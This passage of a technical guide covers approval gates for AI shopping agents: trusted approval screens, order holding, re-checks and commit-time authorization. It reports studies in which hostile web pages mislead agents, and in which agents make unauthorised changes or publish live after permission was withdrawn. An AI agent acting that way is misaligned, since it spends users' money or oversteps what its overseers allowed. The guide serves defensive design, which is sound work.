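| 4 | 73% |
| 8 | 98% |
| None | 100% |

A cap of one reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 99.5% to 95.4%. When the researchers put their strictest monitor in front of the reviewer, no severe action got through, with or without a cap. These results come from simulation, and the exact percentages depend on untested assumptions about the reviewer. A limit is needed even if those assumptions are wrong, because with any fixed chance of a mistake on each request, at least one mistake becomes almost certain if the attacker can ask indefinitely.

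A purchase gate should therefore refuse some orders without asking. For the coffee maker, the user might set a ceiling of $75. The gate would then ask about the $54.67 order, which the user may well accept, and refuse the $87.07 order with the descaling kit outright. The rules fit together like this:

```
for each held order:
    if the total is above the ceiling: refuse
    else if the approver has already refused this order: refuse
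    else if a standing permission covers the order
            and both counters stay within its limits:
        update the counters and release the order
    else if the gate has asked fewer than 3 times in this task: ask
    else: refuse and notify the user
```

The agent must not be able to reset the count, for example by opening a new tab or declaring a new task. An attacker can still use up the three questions on worthless orders, and the gate then also blocks the coffee maker the user wanted. The user has to restart the task or buy the machine by hand, which is a nuisance but costs no money.

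## What the approval screen must show

The user usually hasn't watched the agent put the order together, so they have to decide from the approval screen alone. If the screen shows the coffee maker's price of $46.00 but not the order total, the user will approve the order without knowing that they will pay $54.67.

The gate's own trusted code should take every fact on the screen from the pending order, by reading the order request and the shop's stored basket. It should display those facts in an area that neither the shop's page nor the model can write to. The agent's account and the page's labels are not reliable enough to use instead. Operator misreported the total for Fowler's eggs, and a button marked "Save draft" can send a transfer.

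Irshad and colleagues express the difference as a formula. An ordinary confirmation computes the description σ that the user sees from a label on the page, ℓ, and text from the model, *m*:

σ = f(ℓ, *m*)

An attacker who can write on the page can influence both, and so can make a harmful action look harmless. Security researchers call this "Lies-in-the-Loop". Irshad and colleagues instead compute the description from the action's true parameters θ, such as its recipient and amount, and the user's instruction *I*:

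σ = g(θ, *I*)

For the coffee maker, θ includes the $54.67 and *I* includes the $50 limit, so the screen can show that the order is $4.67 over.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) notes that European payment rules already require part of what the screen must show. A customer who authenticates a remote payment must see the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must stop working if either changes. That is not enough for an agent's purchase, because the agent could pay the right amount to the right shop for the wrong item. In one of the paper's simulations, harmful actions succeeded 20% of the time when the screen showed only the payee and amount, and 6% when it showed everything. The simulated approver's error rates were assumptions, so the direction of the difference matters more than its size.

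### Where to display it

A panel inserted into the shop's page is easy to build, but the shop's scripts can cover it or change its text. Irshad and colleagues put their screen in the browser's own interface, which runs in a separate process that web pages can't reach. An extension can get much the same protection by opening its own window.

The agent must also be unable to press the approval button. An agent that controls the browser through the DevTools Protocol may be able to operate an extension's window as well, and one that controls the whole desktop can click anything on it. In those cases, the approval screen should appear on a device the agent can't operate, such as the user's phone.

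Kodathala and colleagues tested whether a second device helps by showing the same trusted screen on either a phone or the agent's own computer and running scripted attacks against both. The results matched in 137 of 140 comparisons. The other three differed because only the phone version let the approver allow similar actions in future. The second device therefore added no measurable protection, but the attacker never controlled the computer's display in these experiments, which is the situation where a phone would help. If the agent can't reach the approval window, a phone is mainly a convenience for users who are away from their desks.

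### The facts a purchase needs

| Fact | Where the gate reads it | What the user asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Shop, and seller on a marketplace | The order request's destination; the basket for the seller | Not specified |
| Item, with its model, size and colour | The shop's stored basket | "A coffee maker" |
| Quantity | The basket | One |
| Full total, with delivery and tax | The basket, or the total on the checkout page | At most $50 |
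| Delivery address | The order request | Not specified |
| Payment method | The order request; the checkout page for the card's last digits | Not specified |
| Renewal terms | The basket and the checkout page | Not specified |

Renewal terms are the hardest for the gate to read, because a shop may state them only in a sentence near the button. If the gate can't determine whether the order renews, the screen should show "not known", because a blank line would suggest that it doesn't.

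The gate should mark what the user never specified, which it can do by saving the request before the agent opens its first page. But almost nobody mentions their address or card when they ask for a coffee maker. If the gate marked those every time, users would learn to ignore the marks. It is better to label them as the user's usual details, and mark them only when they differ. For this order, the screen could look like this:

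```
----------------------------------------------------------------
BUY THIS?

TOTAL     $54.67         !! $4.67 OVER YOUR $50 LIMIT
          item $46.00 + delivery $4.99 + tax $3.68
Renews    No repeat payments

Shop      kitchen-shop.example           * not in your request
Item      1 x "Drip coffee maker,        * model not in your
          12 cups, black"                  request
Delivery  Standard, $4.99                * not in your request
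Send to   Home, 12 Elm Street            your usual address
Pay with  Visa ending 1234               your usual card

You asked for: "a coffee maker for at most $50"

[ DON'T BUY ]                              [ Buy for $54.67 ]
If you don't answer, the gate will refuse the order.
----------------------------------------------------------------
```

If the basket lists free pickup, the gate could also show that pickup would bring the total to $49.68. The user could then reject the purchase and tell the agent to choose pickup.

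The product name is in quotation marks because the seller wrote it. The gate can confirm that the basket contains an item with that name, but not that the name describes the item accurately. Kodathala and colleagues' card also quotes values, makes invisible characters visible, and shortens long text, with a control to show the rest. Without the shortening, a seller could use a very long product name to push the total off the screen.

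The approval screen should make refusal the default. On Irshad and colleagues' card, "Deny" is the most prominent button and has the keyboard focus, so a user who presses Enter without reading refuses the action. Closing the window should also count as a refusal. The approval button's label should include the amount, such as $54.67, rather than only "OK".

### The Verifiable Action Card

Irshad and colleagues' system, the Verifiable Action Card, is a working version of such a screen, built into a browser based on Chromium. It has five components:

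| Component | What it does |
|---|---|
| Provenance fencing | Marks text from the page as untrusted before the model reads it |
| Action descriptor | Reads the destination, recipient, amount and any uploaded file from the element and its form |
| Approval card | Shows those facts in the browser's own interface, with refusal as the default |
| Risk gating | Flags an action if the user never named its recipient or amount, or only asked the agent to read something |
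| Execution binding | Checks, as the browser sends the request, that the recipient and amount still match what the user approved |

It was tested on 24 small web pages, 13 of which contained attacks. For example, a contact form secretly copied the user's message to an outsider, and a "Pay $20" button submitted an amount of 2000 to an attacker. The other 11 pages had legitimate tasks, such as a $20 payment the user had authorised. The server recorded each submission, so the results did not depend on the agent's report.

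Each agent ran under four conditions: no gate, a confirmation built from the page's button label, the card, and the card without provenance fencing.

| Condition | Agent reached the harmful step | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Questions per legitimate task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 83% | 78% | 80% | 0 |
| Confirmation from page labels | 74% | 72% | 77% | 1.00 |
| Verifiable Action Card | 76% | 0% | 78% | 0.94 |
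| Card without provenance fencing | 79% | 0% | 77% | 0.95 |

The agents were nearly as easy to mislead with the card as without it, but none of the attacks succeeded with the card in place. The card blocked no legitimate tasks, so the 22% that failed did so for other reasons. The card worked equally well without the fencing, which suggests the protection came from the facts read at the moment of action and the rules applied to them.

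The label-based confirmation barely helped. The 293 trials work out to about 73 per condition, of which roughly 40 would have been attacks. The drop from 78% to 72% is therefore a difference of two or three attacks, which could easily be chance.

The samples for several models were also small. Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b account for 248 of the 293 trials. Qwen3-32B had 20, Llama 4 Scout 18 and Qwen3.6-27B only 7, spread over all the conditions. A separate comparison on GPT-4.1 used 20 trials. The card's attack success rate was 0% on every model, but for most of them that figure is based on only a few attacks.

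#### What the 0% measures

The approver was a short program that, when given the card, refused every action flagged as high risk. It would have done the same if the card had shown only the flag. The 0% therefore means that the system flagged the attacks or caught a changed request before it left the browser. It doesn't measure whether a person would have noticed the wrong recipient.

The comparison with ordinary confirmations is also uneven, because the program that simulated the human used different rules in the two conditions. Irshad and colleagues describe the simulated human as identical in both apart from the evidence it received. With the label-based confirmation, it refused only if the label contained "delete", "transfer", "wire", "withdraw" or "pay" and the user's task did not. Real people might catch more bad actions than this rule if they are careful, or fewer than the program did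 with the card if they are tired. The researchers acknowledge that measuring how often people catch bad actions would take a study with human participants.

#### Adapting the card to purchases

The card's rules need changes to work at a checkout. The rule for amounts flags any figure the user did not literally name, so it would flag not only the $54.67 order but also the $49.68 order with free pickup, which is within the $50 limit. A purchase gate has to treat the $50 as a maximum rather than an exact amount.

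A missing amount is a bigger problem because it raises no flag. WooCommerce's order request doesn't include the total, so the approval card could treat the amount of the $54.67 order as low risk.

The rule for recipients also works badly for purchases, because it looks for form fields with names such as "email" and "address", which at a checkout usually hold the buyer's own details. The card could then show the buyer's home address as the recipient of the money. A purchase gate should instead take the shop's name from the destination of the order request.

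### Whether people read the screen

There appears to be no published study of people approving an agent's real purchases. The nearest evidence comes from simulated purchases, recordings of agents, and cryptocurrency wallets.

In Yan's simulation, the screens described each action truthfully but did not mark which purchases were unrequested. About a third of the people asked about every action still approved the unrequested insurance and lounge pass. The simulation doesn't show whether the marks on the coffee maker screen would help. Among participants who had set their own rules, Yan found 56 cases in which someone had said beforehand that the assistant should never take an action, but had chosen to be asked about it. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases. Participants felt in control under all of the designs, including the one that blocked the fewest unwanted actions, so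 a developer can't judge an approval screen by asking users whether they feel in control.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, had 22 people oversee recordings of Operator on mock websites, including shops. Each site contained a manipulative design, such as a preselected option or a hidden condition. When Operator asked for confirmation, such as before placing an order, participants almost always examined what it was about to do. This is encouraging for a gate that requests approval only when the agent tries to place an order.

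Participants overseeing the agent narrowed their attention to whatever it had chosen. One accepted the agent's choice of trash bags and realised only on returning to the site that they might be too small. Participants also often missed relevant information that a page had disguised. Only 33% of those overseeing the agent avoided this trap, compared with 20% of those doing the task alone. With about 11 people in each group, the difference could be chance, but both rates are low. The approval screen should therefore show the item's size and any renewal terms, even if the shop puts them in small print.

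*What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) provides the best evidence that a clearer screen helps. It studies cryptocurrency wallets, which ask users to approve transactions, often in technical language. In an experiment with 128 people, those who saw plain-language explanations and risk warnings identified risky requests more accurately than those who saw an ordinary wallet screen, and found the task less demanding.

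Even experienced users check only a few things. In Qin and Duan's survey of 50 people, 78% checked the amount and 71% the recipient's address, but few looked at details like the expiry time. Buyers are likely to overlook renewal terms on a purchase screen too, so the drawing puts them directly under the total. In another test, 40% of 30 people would have signed a phishing request, and their confidence in that decision averaged 3.8 out of 5.

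These studies used simulated tasks, and the participants' own money was not at stake. People may read more carefully when it is.

#### Whether to include the agent's explanation

Users often want to know why the agent chose a product. In a study by Tang and colleagues, 13 of 22 participants said they had to guess the agent's reasons, and one assumed it had picked the cheapest item. But an explanation on the approval screen would be written by the model, so if the model has been misled, the explanation will mislead the user too.

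Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on the screen. False explanations led to a harmful action 54% of the time, whether or not the screen also showed the trusted facts. Removing the explanation cut the rate to 5%. Real people presumably fall between that approver and one who reads only the facts.

A purchase screen should leave out the agent's explanation, which users can read in the chat before they decide. The gate can supply some background itself, without relying on the agent. For example, it could count the product pages the agent opened and report that the agent looked at three coffee makers.

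### Language models as approvers

Some products let a language model approve actions instead of a person. Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found that the agents tended either to ask the user often or to rely on automated reviewers that gave the user little insight or control.

Such reviewers also depend heavily on what the screen shows. Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 models the user's request together with a proposed action, such as an email or a payment. Of these actions, 23 were harmful and 11 were harmless but looked slightly unusual. The models refused 30% of the harmful actions when given only the agent's description, and 98% when given the trusted card. Every model improved, with individual refusal rates ranging from 13% to 52% with the description and from 90% to 100% with the card.

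The models also refused 16% of the harmless actions when they saw the card, compared with none when they saw the agent's description. Most of these refusals occurred because the test emails and files contained placeholder text, and the models objected that the agent was sending a placeholder instead of the real report. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. GPT-6 Luna Pro refused 39% of the harmless actions, while Gemini 4 Argon refused none and still caught every harmful one.

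The agent's explanation made little difference to these reviewers' decisions. Removing it from the card changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any model. This result may not hold for people.

A purchase gate can use such a model to add a warning to the approval screen. If the user asked for a coffee maker and the basket contains a $45 coffee grinder, a spending limit won't catch the mistake, but a model that compares the request with the basket probably will. A mistaken warning delays the user by only a few seconds, so even a 16% rate would be tolerable for someone who buys only a few things a month. Like other model checks, this one should never release an order, and it can't determine whether the user would rather pay the extra $4.67 or go without coffee.

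## Holding the order and releasing only what was approved

When the approver presses "Buy for $54.67", the gate still has to make sure that the shop receives that order, at that price, and only once. Minutes may have passed since the agent clicked the final button, and in that time the delivery charge may have changed, the agent may have clicked again, or the checkout page may have timed out.

### The gate's states

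The gate detects an order request and holds it in the browser. It then shows the purchase on the approval screen, where the approver can approve or refuse it before it expires. After an approval, the gate re-checks the purchase against the shop's basket and, if nothing has changed, releases the request once.

```
for each order request r, one at a time:           # detected
    hold r                                         # held
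    if another order in this task is held, or has
            gone out and its result is unknown:
        refuse r and stop
    while the task has questions left:
        p = the purchase, read from r and the shop's basket
        if p is above the user's ceiling: refuse r and stop
        show p to the approver                     # shown
        wait up to 10 minutes for an answer
        if the answer is not "approve":
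            refuse r and stop                      # refused or expired
        q = the purchase, read again               # re-checked
        if q equals p:
            record on disk that the approval is used
            send r and stop                        # released once
    refuse r

if any step fails before r is sent: refuse r
if any step fails after that: mark the result as unknown
```

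The gate marks the approval as used before it sends the request. If it crashes between the two steps, the user has to approve the coffee maker again. If the gate sent the request first, a crash could leave the approval looking unused after the order had gone out, and the restarted gate might send a second order.

A crash in the gate also stops the code that would have refused the request, so the developer has to know what happens to a request that is being held at the time. Zendriver, a library for controlling Chrome, tries to continue a paused request if the code handling it crashes, so that Chrome doesn't hold the request indefinitely. That is sensible for most programs, but here it would send the order. A developer using such a library needs to change this behaviour so that the request fails instead.

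### Pausing the request or submitting a new one

The program above pauses the original request. If the browser API doesn't allow that, as with Chrome's webRequest, the gate has to cancel the first attempt and let the agent resubmit the order after a human approves it.

| | Pause the request | Cancel and submit again |
|---|---|---|
| What reaches the shop | The request the gate examined | A new request, which may differ |
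| If the approver is slow | The page may give up, or the session may expire | The approver can take hours |
| Price | May change during the wait | May change during the wait or before the new attempt |
| Duplicates | The agent may click again during the wait | The agent may submit more than once after the approval |
| How long the approval must last | Until the re-check, usually about a second | Until the agent reaches the button again |

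The Chrome DevTools documentation gives no time limit for a paused request, so the limits come from the page and the shop. A script on the checkout page may cancel its own request after, for example, 60 seconds. The shop may reject a request that arrives after the session or the request's one-time token has expired. In either case, the order normally fails without a charge.

The gate should detect when the page cancels the held request, or the user may approve an order that can no longer be sent. For programs that control the browser through the WebDriver BiDi protocol, Chrome reports the cancellation immediately, but Firefox doesn't while the request is held, according to jdescottes's Mozilla bug report, *fetchError event is not received for intercepted requests*.

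It is better to pause the request when the approver is likely to answer within a few minutes, and to cancel it when the approver may be asleep or in a meeting. If approval comes after a cancellation, the gate keeps it for a short time, perhaps two minutes, and checks the new request as carefully as the first.

### What to tell the agent while it waits

If the agent isn't told that the order is on hold, it sees only a checkout page that has stopped responding. It may reload the page, start again or buy from another shop. The program running the agent should pause the agent's loop if it can. Otherwise, it should give the agent a short message saying that the user is reviewing the order, the shop has not received it, and the agent should not submit it again or change the basket.

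Good evidence supports sending this message without waiting for the agent to ask. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) gave five models 18 tasks that involved changing a record. The instructions allowed the change only while the owner's approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. Some agents were told nothing, some received a notice, and some had a tool for checking the status. The table counts the runs, out of 36 unless stated, in which the agent completed the task with an unauthorised change.

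| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Claude Fable 5's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the requests. The status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but most of the other models seldom used it. A notice helped every model but could not replace enforcement. Of Qwen's 15 unauthorised changes, 12 went out before a notice could have arrived.

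The agent also needs the reason an order failed. If the gate only makes the request fail, the page may display a connection error, and the agent will reasonably try again. With fulfillRequest, the gate can return an error code and an explanation, though the page may not display it. A message through the agent's own program is more dependable. It should give the reason, for example "refused: over the $50 limit", so that the agent can look for free pickup.

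### Repeated clicks and duplicate orders

Even a careful agent may order twice while the gate holds its first request, because it may check the order history, find no coffee maker and conclude that the order was lost.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often this happens. Nine models worked with six simulated services, including billing and email, and Li made selected requests fail in different ways. The instructions told the agents to do everything exactly once. The six strongest models produced duplicates at these rates:

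| What happened to the first request | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| It succeeded, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| It was still on its way when the agent stopped waiting | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

The models did well in the first case because they checked before trying again. In the second case, they were misled when they checked because the request had not yet taken effect. An order held by a gate looks to the agent just like a request that has not yet taken effect.

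Li proves that however often an agent checks the order history, it cannot rule out duplicate orders unless the delay is limited. Suppose an agent always replaces a lost order within time *T*, and a completed order takes time *λ* to appear in the history. If the first request arrives after a delay *δ* > *T* + *λ*, the agent will already have ordered again, because until then it cannot tell a delayed order from a lost one. An agent that gives up on an order after two minutes will therefore repeat one that the gate holds for five.

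The gate can prevent this because it tracks the request it is holding. It should allow only one pending order per task and refuse any other, without opening a second approval screen. If the agent changed the basket before it clicked again, the re-check will detect the difference. An agent with purchases at two shops has to place them one after the other, which is a small inconvenience compared with buying the same item twice.

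#### When the shop's reply is lost

After releasing an order, the gate can be in the same position as Li's agents. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) counts a retry as justified only if there is proof that the first attempt did not run, or a guarantee that a repeat will have no further effect. The gate has that proof if it cancelled the request itself, but not if it sent the request and received no reply, even if the order history is empty.

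Waiting helps only if delays are short. When every delayed request in Li's tests arrived after 90 seconds, a program that waited 120 seconds before checking got 99% of runs right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a program that waited an hour got only 84% right. Automatic retries reduced the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. A purchase gate should therefore never resend an order automatically. It should tell the user that the result is unknown and block further orders in that task until the user has checked with the shop.

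The guarantee that Liu and colleagues describe usually comes from an idempotency key, a code that the client attaches to a request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result and does nothing more. When Li made keys available for every action that could create a duplicate, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The agents reused the original key in 432 retries of delayed requests, and none produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key for the retry.

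The gate should choose the key, because models can choose inconsistently. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called a second key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key".

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds the key from the action itself:

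k = hash(agent, type of action, contents, time period)

This formula works poorly for purchases. At a shop like the WooCommerce example, the contents of the order request don't include the item, so orders for a coffee maker and a kettle in the same period could get the same key. Two attempts at the same purchase in different periods would get different keys, and both could go through. A random key, created once for each purchase and stored with the approval, avoids both problems.

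Chrome lets the gate add a key as a header when it continues a request, but the header doesn't carry over if the shop redirects the request. The key does nothing unless the shop recognises it. For an ordinary shop, the best the gate can do is allow one order at a time and never retry automatically.

### Tying the approval to one purchase

To limit an approval to the purchase on the screen, the gate can use a fingerprint, a short code that a hash function computes from the details:

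F = H(shop, items, quantities, total, currency, address, payment method, renewal terms)

A change to any detail produces a different fingerprint. The gate stores the fingerprint F with a random approval number *n* and an expiry time *t*. It releases the order only if the current purchase's fingerprint equals F, *n* is unused and *t* has not passed. A gate that runs in one program could compare the details directly. The fingerprint is useful when the approver answers on a phone, because the phone can sign the fingerprint and return it to the gate.

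#### The total changes from $54.67 to $59.66

Suppose the shop withdraws its $4.99 delivery option while the user is reading the approval screen, and selects express delivery for $9.98 instead.

| Time | Event | Total in the shop's basket |
|---|---|---|
| 3:00:00 | The agent clicks the final button, and the gate holds the request | $54.67 |
| 3:00:01 | The gate shows the approval screen | $54.67 |
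| 3:02:10 | The shop switches the basket to express delivery | $59.66 |
| 3:02:40 | The user presses "Buy for $54.67" | $59.66 |
| 3:02:41 | The gate reads the basket again and discards the approval | $59.66 |
| 3:02:42 | The gate shows a new screen with the delivery charge marked as changed | $59.66 |

The user agreed to go $4.67 over the limit, not $9.66, so the gate has to request approval again. If the total had fallen and nothing else had changed, the gate could reasonably release the order. But a cheaper delivery method may be slower, so the gate should request approval again if the method changes, even when the change saves money.

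A fingerprint of the order request alone would not have detected the change. A WooCommerce shop keeps the total in the stored basket, so the request held at 3:00:00 is byte-for-byte identical to one that buys the coffee maker for $59.66. Pausing the request preserves its contents but does not lock in the price that the shop will compute, so the gate has to read the basket again. The re-check in Irshad and colleagues' Verifiable Action Card also has no amount to compare at such a shop, because the request does not contain one.

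#### The gap that remains

Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, where a program checks a fact and then acts after the fact has changed. *Atomicity for Agents* tested ten browser agents for it. In one test, the user wanted a ticket only if it cost at most $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had read the page. All ten agents failed. Warning one of the agents that pages can change made no measurable difference.

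Checking the page immediately before each action prevented the failure in all 14 test cases, each run ten times. It shortened the gap between reading the page and acting on it from about 10 seconds to 0.13 seconds. The re-check matters more for a purchase gate, where the gap is much longer because people take minutes to answer. The gate can also block requests from the agent's tabs that would change the basket during the wait.

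The shop could still change the delivery charge after the gate's last reading and before processing the order. The user might also change the same basket on a phone, which the gate in the browser can't prevent.

### Commit-time authorization

Santos-Grueiro proposed a stricter rule in July 2026 and revised the work in November. Under commit-time authorization, a service may record an action only if a complete and current justification for it exists at that moment. The justification can require five kinds of evidence:

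| Evidence | What it establishes | For the coffee maker |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval covers this exact action | The user approved this order and has not withdrawn the approval |
| Premise | The facts behind the approval still hold | The basket still comes to $54.67 |
| Dependency | The necessary earlier steps have finished | The shop has finished updating the delivery address |
| Binding | The action is the one the approval describes | The request orders this basket from this shop |
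| Eligibility | The agent may still act in this way | The user has not cancelled the task |

All the evidence has to belong to the same approval. Suppose the user approves the order at $54.67, the total rises to $59.66, and the user approves the new total but then withdraws that approval. A program that checked each kind of evidence separately would find an approval still in force (the first) and an approval that matches the basket (the second), so it would place a $59.66 order that the user no longer wants. Discarding an approval as soon as the purchase changes prevents this.

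CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's implementation, checks the available approvals one by one. It verifies the signatures on the evidence, looks up the current facts and compares the approval with the requested action. If it finds a complete justification, it passes the action to the service that will record it, and that service makes the final check.

#### Approvals that failed in real products

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for flaws, since fixed, in the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code and the general agent OpenClaw. In 12, the approval did not cover what the agent executed, even though nothing had changed between approval and execution. For example, OpenClaw displayed a command for approval but left out some of its arguments. In the other five, the approval remained valid after a change that should have invalidated it, such as somebody rewriting an approved script.

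Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, and the selection included only failures of this kind, so the collection doesn't show how common they are. But it is a useful warning against relying on the re-check alone. Reading the basket twice would catch the new delivery charge, but not a monthly renewal that both the approval screen and the fingerprint left out, because the two readings would match.

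#### Tests with LangChain and OpenHands

The agent framework LangChain has a component that pauses an agent's action until a person approves it. Santos-Grueiro altered the relevant facts during these pauses. LangChain then executed the approved actions without checking again, making 28 unauthorised changes in 23 runs. With CommitGate added, the system refused all 28 in matching runs. A more careful model could not have prevented these changes, because it had no turn between the facts being altered and the action being executed.

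In a separate LangChain case without any interference, each of the five models asked for approval of two changes to the same ticket at once. The first change altered the ticket, so the second no longer matched what the approver had seen. LangChain made the second change anyway in all five runs, while the protected version refused it. A purchase gate would face the same problem if a user approved two orders together and the first used up a discount that the second depended on.

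The other main test used OpenHands, which runs coding agents. The agents fixed software bugs and then tried to publish the result to the live version, although the owner had withdrawn permission to do so. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 published in all 12 runs when the service checked only that the code was unchanged. When the service also checked the permission, it blocked the live publication every time. In 11 of those 12 runs, the agent then published to a test version for which it had separate permission, as its instructions suggested. A shopping agent that receives a clear refusal might similarly switch to free pickup.

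The protected systems did well partly because they enforced exactly the rules the tests broke. The failures without protection are more informative, because the agents' work otherwise looked successful.

CommitGate added less than 1 millisecond on average to a process that took 47 to 57 milliseconds. This increase was measured against a simpler program that used the same evidence and rules, so it does not include all the time spent on checking. For a purchase, both the increase and the full checking time are negligible next to the time the approver needs.

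### Why the shop has to take part

The strongest version of the guarantee requires the service to check the approval and record the action in one indivisible step, so that nothing can change in between. Santos-Grueiro gives a computer-checked proof that every recorded action then has a valid justification, assuming that the evidence is truthful and complete and that no action can bypass the check.

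A test with separate approval and ticket services shows why a check by the client is not enough. The owner withdrew an approval while the ticket itself stayed the same, and each combination ran 15 times with the same result:

| Where the check happens | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn after the check |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket service checks only that the ticket is unchanged | Change made | Change made |
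| The client reads both services again before sending | Change stopped | Change made |
| The ticket service checks a CommitGate reservation as it records the change | Change stopped | Change stopped |

A gate in the browser is in the same position as the client in the second row. For the coffee maker, the change is usually in the basket rather than the approval, but the gap is the same.

The reservation in the last row is a single-use permission that the approval service issues for one exact action. For a purchase, it might authorise one order at $54.67, for version 7 of the basket, within the next 10 seconds. The shop would verify the basket's version, mark the reservation as used and create the order in a single database transaction. If the delivery charge had changed, the basket would be at version 8 and the shop would refuse the order.

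Tying a reservation to a version also stops duplicates. In every burst of the cloud tests, Santos-Grueiro sent 16 requests at once for the same version of a record. One succeeded, and the service refused the other 15 because the first change had advanced the version and made their reservations out of date.

If the user withdraws approval after the reservation has been sent, the shop can still accept the reservation until it expires. A shorter expiry time limits this risk but can cause legitimate orders to fail. In one desktop test with 16 simultaneous requests for different records, almost none finished within 100 milliseconds, but about 99% finished within one second.

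A browser gate can't make a shop do any of this. It can send a reservation or a basket version with the order, but a shop that doesn't recognise them will ignore them and charge the total of its own basket. After releasing an order, the gate should therefore compare the total on the shop's confirmation with the approved amount. If the confirmation shows $59.66 instead of the approved amount, the gate should alert the user immediately, while the shop may still be willing to cancel.

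## Where gates fail, and tests that reveal it

A gate can check only the orders that pass through it. If an order bypasses the gate, the shop receives it without human approval and the gate doesn't log it. The user finds out from a confirmation email or a card charge. The gate should compare the shop's order history with its own log and stop the agent if the history contains an order that nobody approved.

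### Traffic the gate does not inspect

A gate built for ordinary requests doesn't hold WebSocket messages. In Chrome, an extension using webRequest can block the request that opens a WebSocket but can't intercept the messages that follow, according to Chrome for Developers. The same applies to WebTransport, a newer kind of connection that also stays open. If a shop accepts orders over either one, the extension has to allow or refuse the connection before there is an order to review.

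Playwright gives a developer more control, through a separate kind of route for WebSockets. The developer has to register it before the page opens the connection, because Playwright doesn't route existing WebSockets. Playwright's *WebSocketRoute* explains that once the route connects to the server, messages pass in both directions by default. If the developer adds a handler for the page's messages, they reach the shop only when the handler sends them. The gate can then hold an order while the user decides, provided it can identify which message is the order. If it can't parse the format, it should leave the WebSocket unconnected. The developer should then test the checkout, because the page may wait for a reply that never comes.

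When a service worker relays a page's request, Playwright reports two requests, one from the page and one from the worker, and a gate can hold only the worker's. If the gate looks up that request's frame to find out which tab it came from, it will get an error, because a worker has no frame. The gate has to catch that error and refuse the order.

A Playwright route on a single page also misses the first request of a pop-up window. If a checkout form opens its result in a new window, that request may be the order itself. A route on the browser context catches it, but page routes take precedence over context routes, so a developer who later adds a page route should check that orders still reach the gate.

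Missing permissions can leave a similar gap in a Chrome extension. Chrome lets an extension intercept a request only if it has permission for both the request's address and the site that started it. Suppose the gate has permission for the shop selling the coffee maker, but not for the payment company whose express button sits in a frame on the page. The gate will miss an order sent from that frame to the shop. It needs permission for both sites, and the developer should test the express button separately.

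None of these tools inspects traffic from another program. An agent that can also send email could order from a small shop by writing to it. Hossen acknowledges this limit in the authority envelope gate, which protects only the addresses where a service installs it, not other addresses with the same effect. The best remedy is to keep the shop's session and the saved card only in the gated browser. The agent's other tools should have no access to shops or payment accounts, and a proxy can block orders from any program that needs the internet.

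### Rules that no longer match the shop

Suppose the shop selling the coffee maker changes its order URL from "checkout" to "place-order". If the gate blocks requests it doesn't recognize, every purchase there fails and the user soon complains. If it lets them through, purchases happen without approval, and nobody complains until the agent buys something the user didn't want.

According to Meng and colleagues, a gate needs new rules when a shop adds an address, changes what a request's parameters cover, or changes what happens at an existing address. The last change is the hardest to detect. If the shop starts placing the order as soon as the browser submits the delivery choice, that request still matches its entry on the harmless list, so the gate lets it through. Only a test purchase would show that the request's effect has changed.

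A shop that uses one address for every operation can rename its order operation without changing the address, so the gate should treat an unfamiliar name as a possible order. Some shops accept several operations in one request, so the gate has to check each one.

Rules can also fail to load. Chrome's *browser.declarativeNetRequest* explains that Chrome ignores invalid rules in a packaged extension's rule files and shows errors only for the unpacked copy that a developer tests. Rules that an extension adds for one session disappear when the browser closes or the extension updates. With webRequest, a mistake in the arguments can prevent Chrome from registering the gate's code. In each case, the gate blocks nothing even though the extension's icon still appears.

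A start-up check catches the worst of these failures. Before the agent begins, the gate opens a test page that sends a request to the developer's own server, at an address the gate should block. If the server receives the request, the gate doesn't let the agent start. Passing this check shows that the gate is running, but not that its rule for each shop is current. To test the rules, the developer can schedule a test checkout at each of the most popular shops and refuse the order on the approval screen. The test should use a cheap item, because the purchase will go through if the gate fails.

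### Commitments made before the final step

A "Buy now" button on a product page may place an order immediately, using the saved address and card. The agent never opens the checkout page, so a gate that reads the total there has no total to show the approver. If the gate can't get the total from the shop some other way, it should block the order and tell the agent to use the basket.

Free trials are harder to catch because they may not change the price. Suppose the shop offers a free bag of coffee with the machine, followed by a $12 bag every month, and the agent leaves the box ticked. The order still comes to $54.67, so a spending limit doesn't catch the subscription. The first sign is a $12 charge a month after the user approved the purchase.

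Some trial subscriptions start without an order. The user enters a card, which the service stores and charges later. A gate should therefore treat any request that starts a trial or authorises future charges as an order request, even if the amount due is zero. The approval screen should show the later price and the date of the first charge.

Other commitments come without a payment. A hotel booking may carry a cancellation fee even if the guest pays on arrival, and an auction bid becomes a purchase if nobody bids higher. After payment, some shops make another offer that the buyer can accept with one click. When developers record a checkout, they should also follow these offers, and write a rule for any request that obliges the user to pay now or later.

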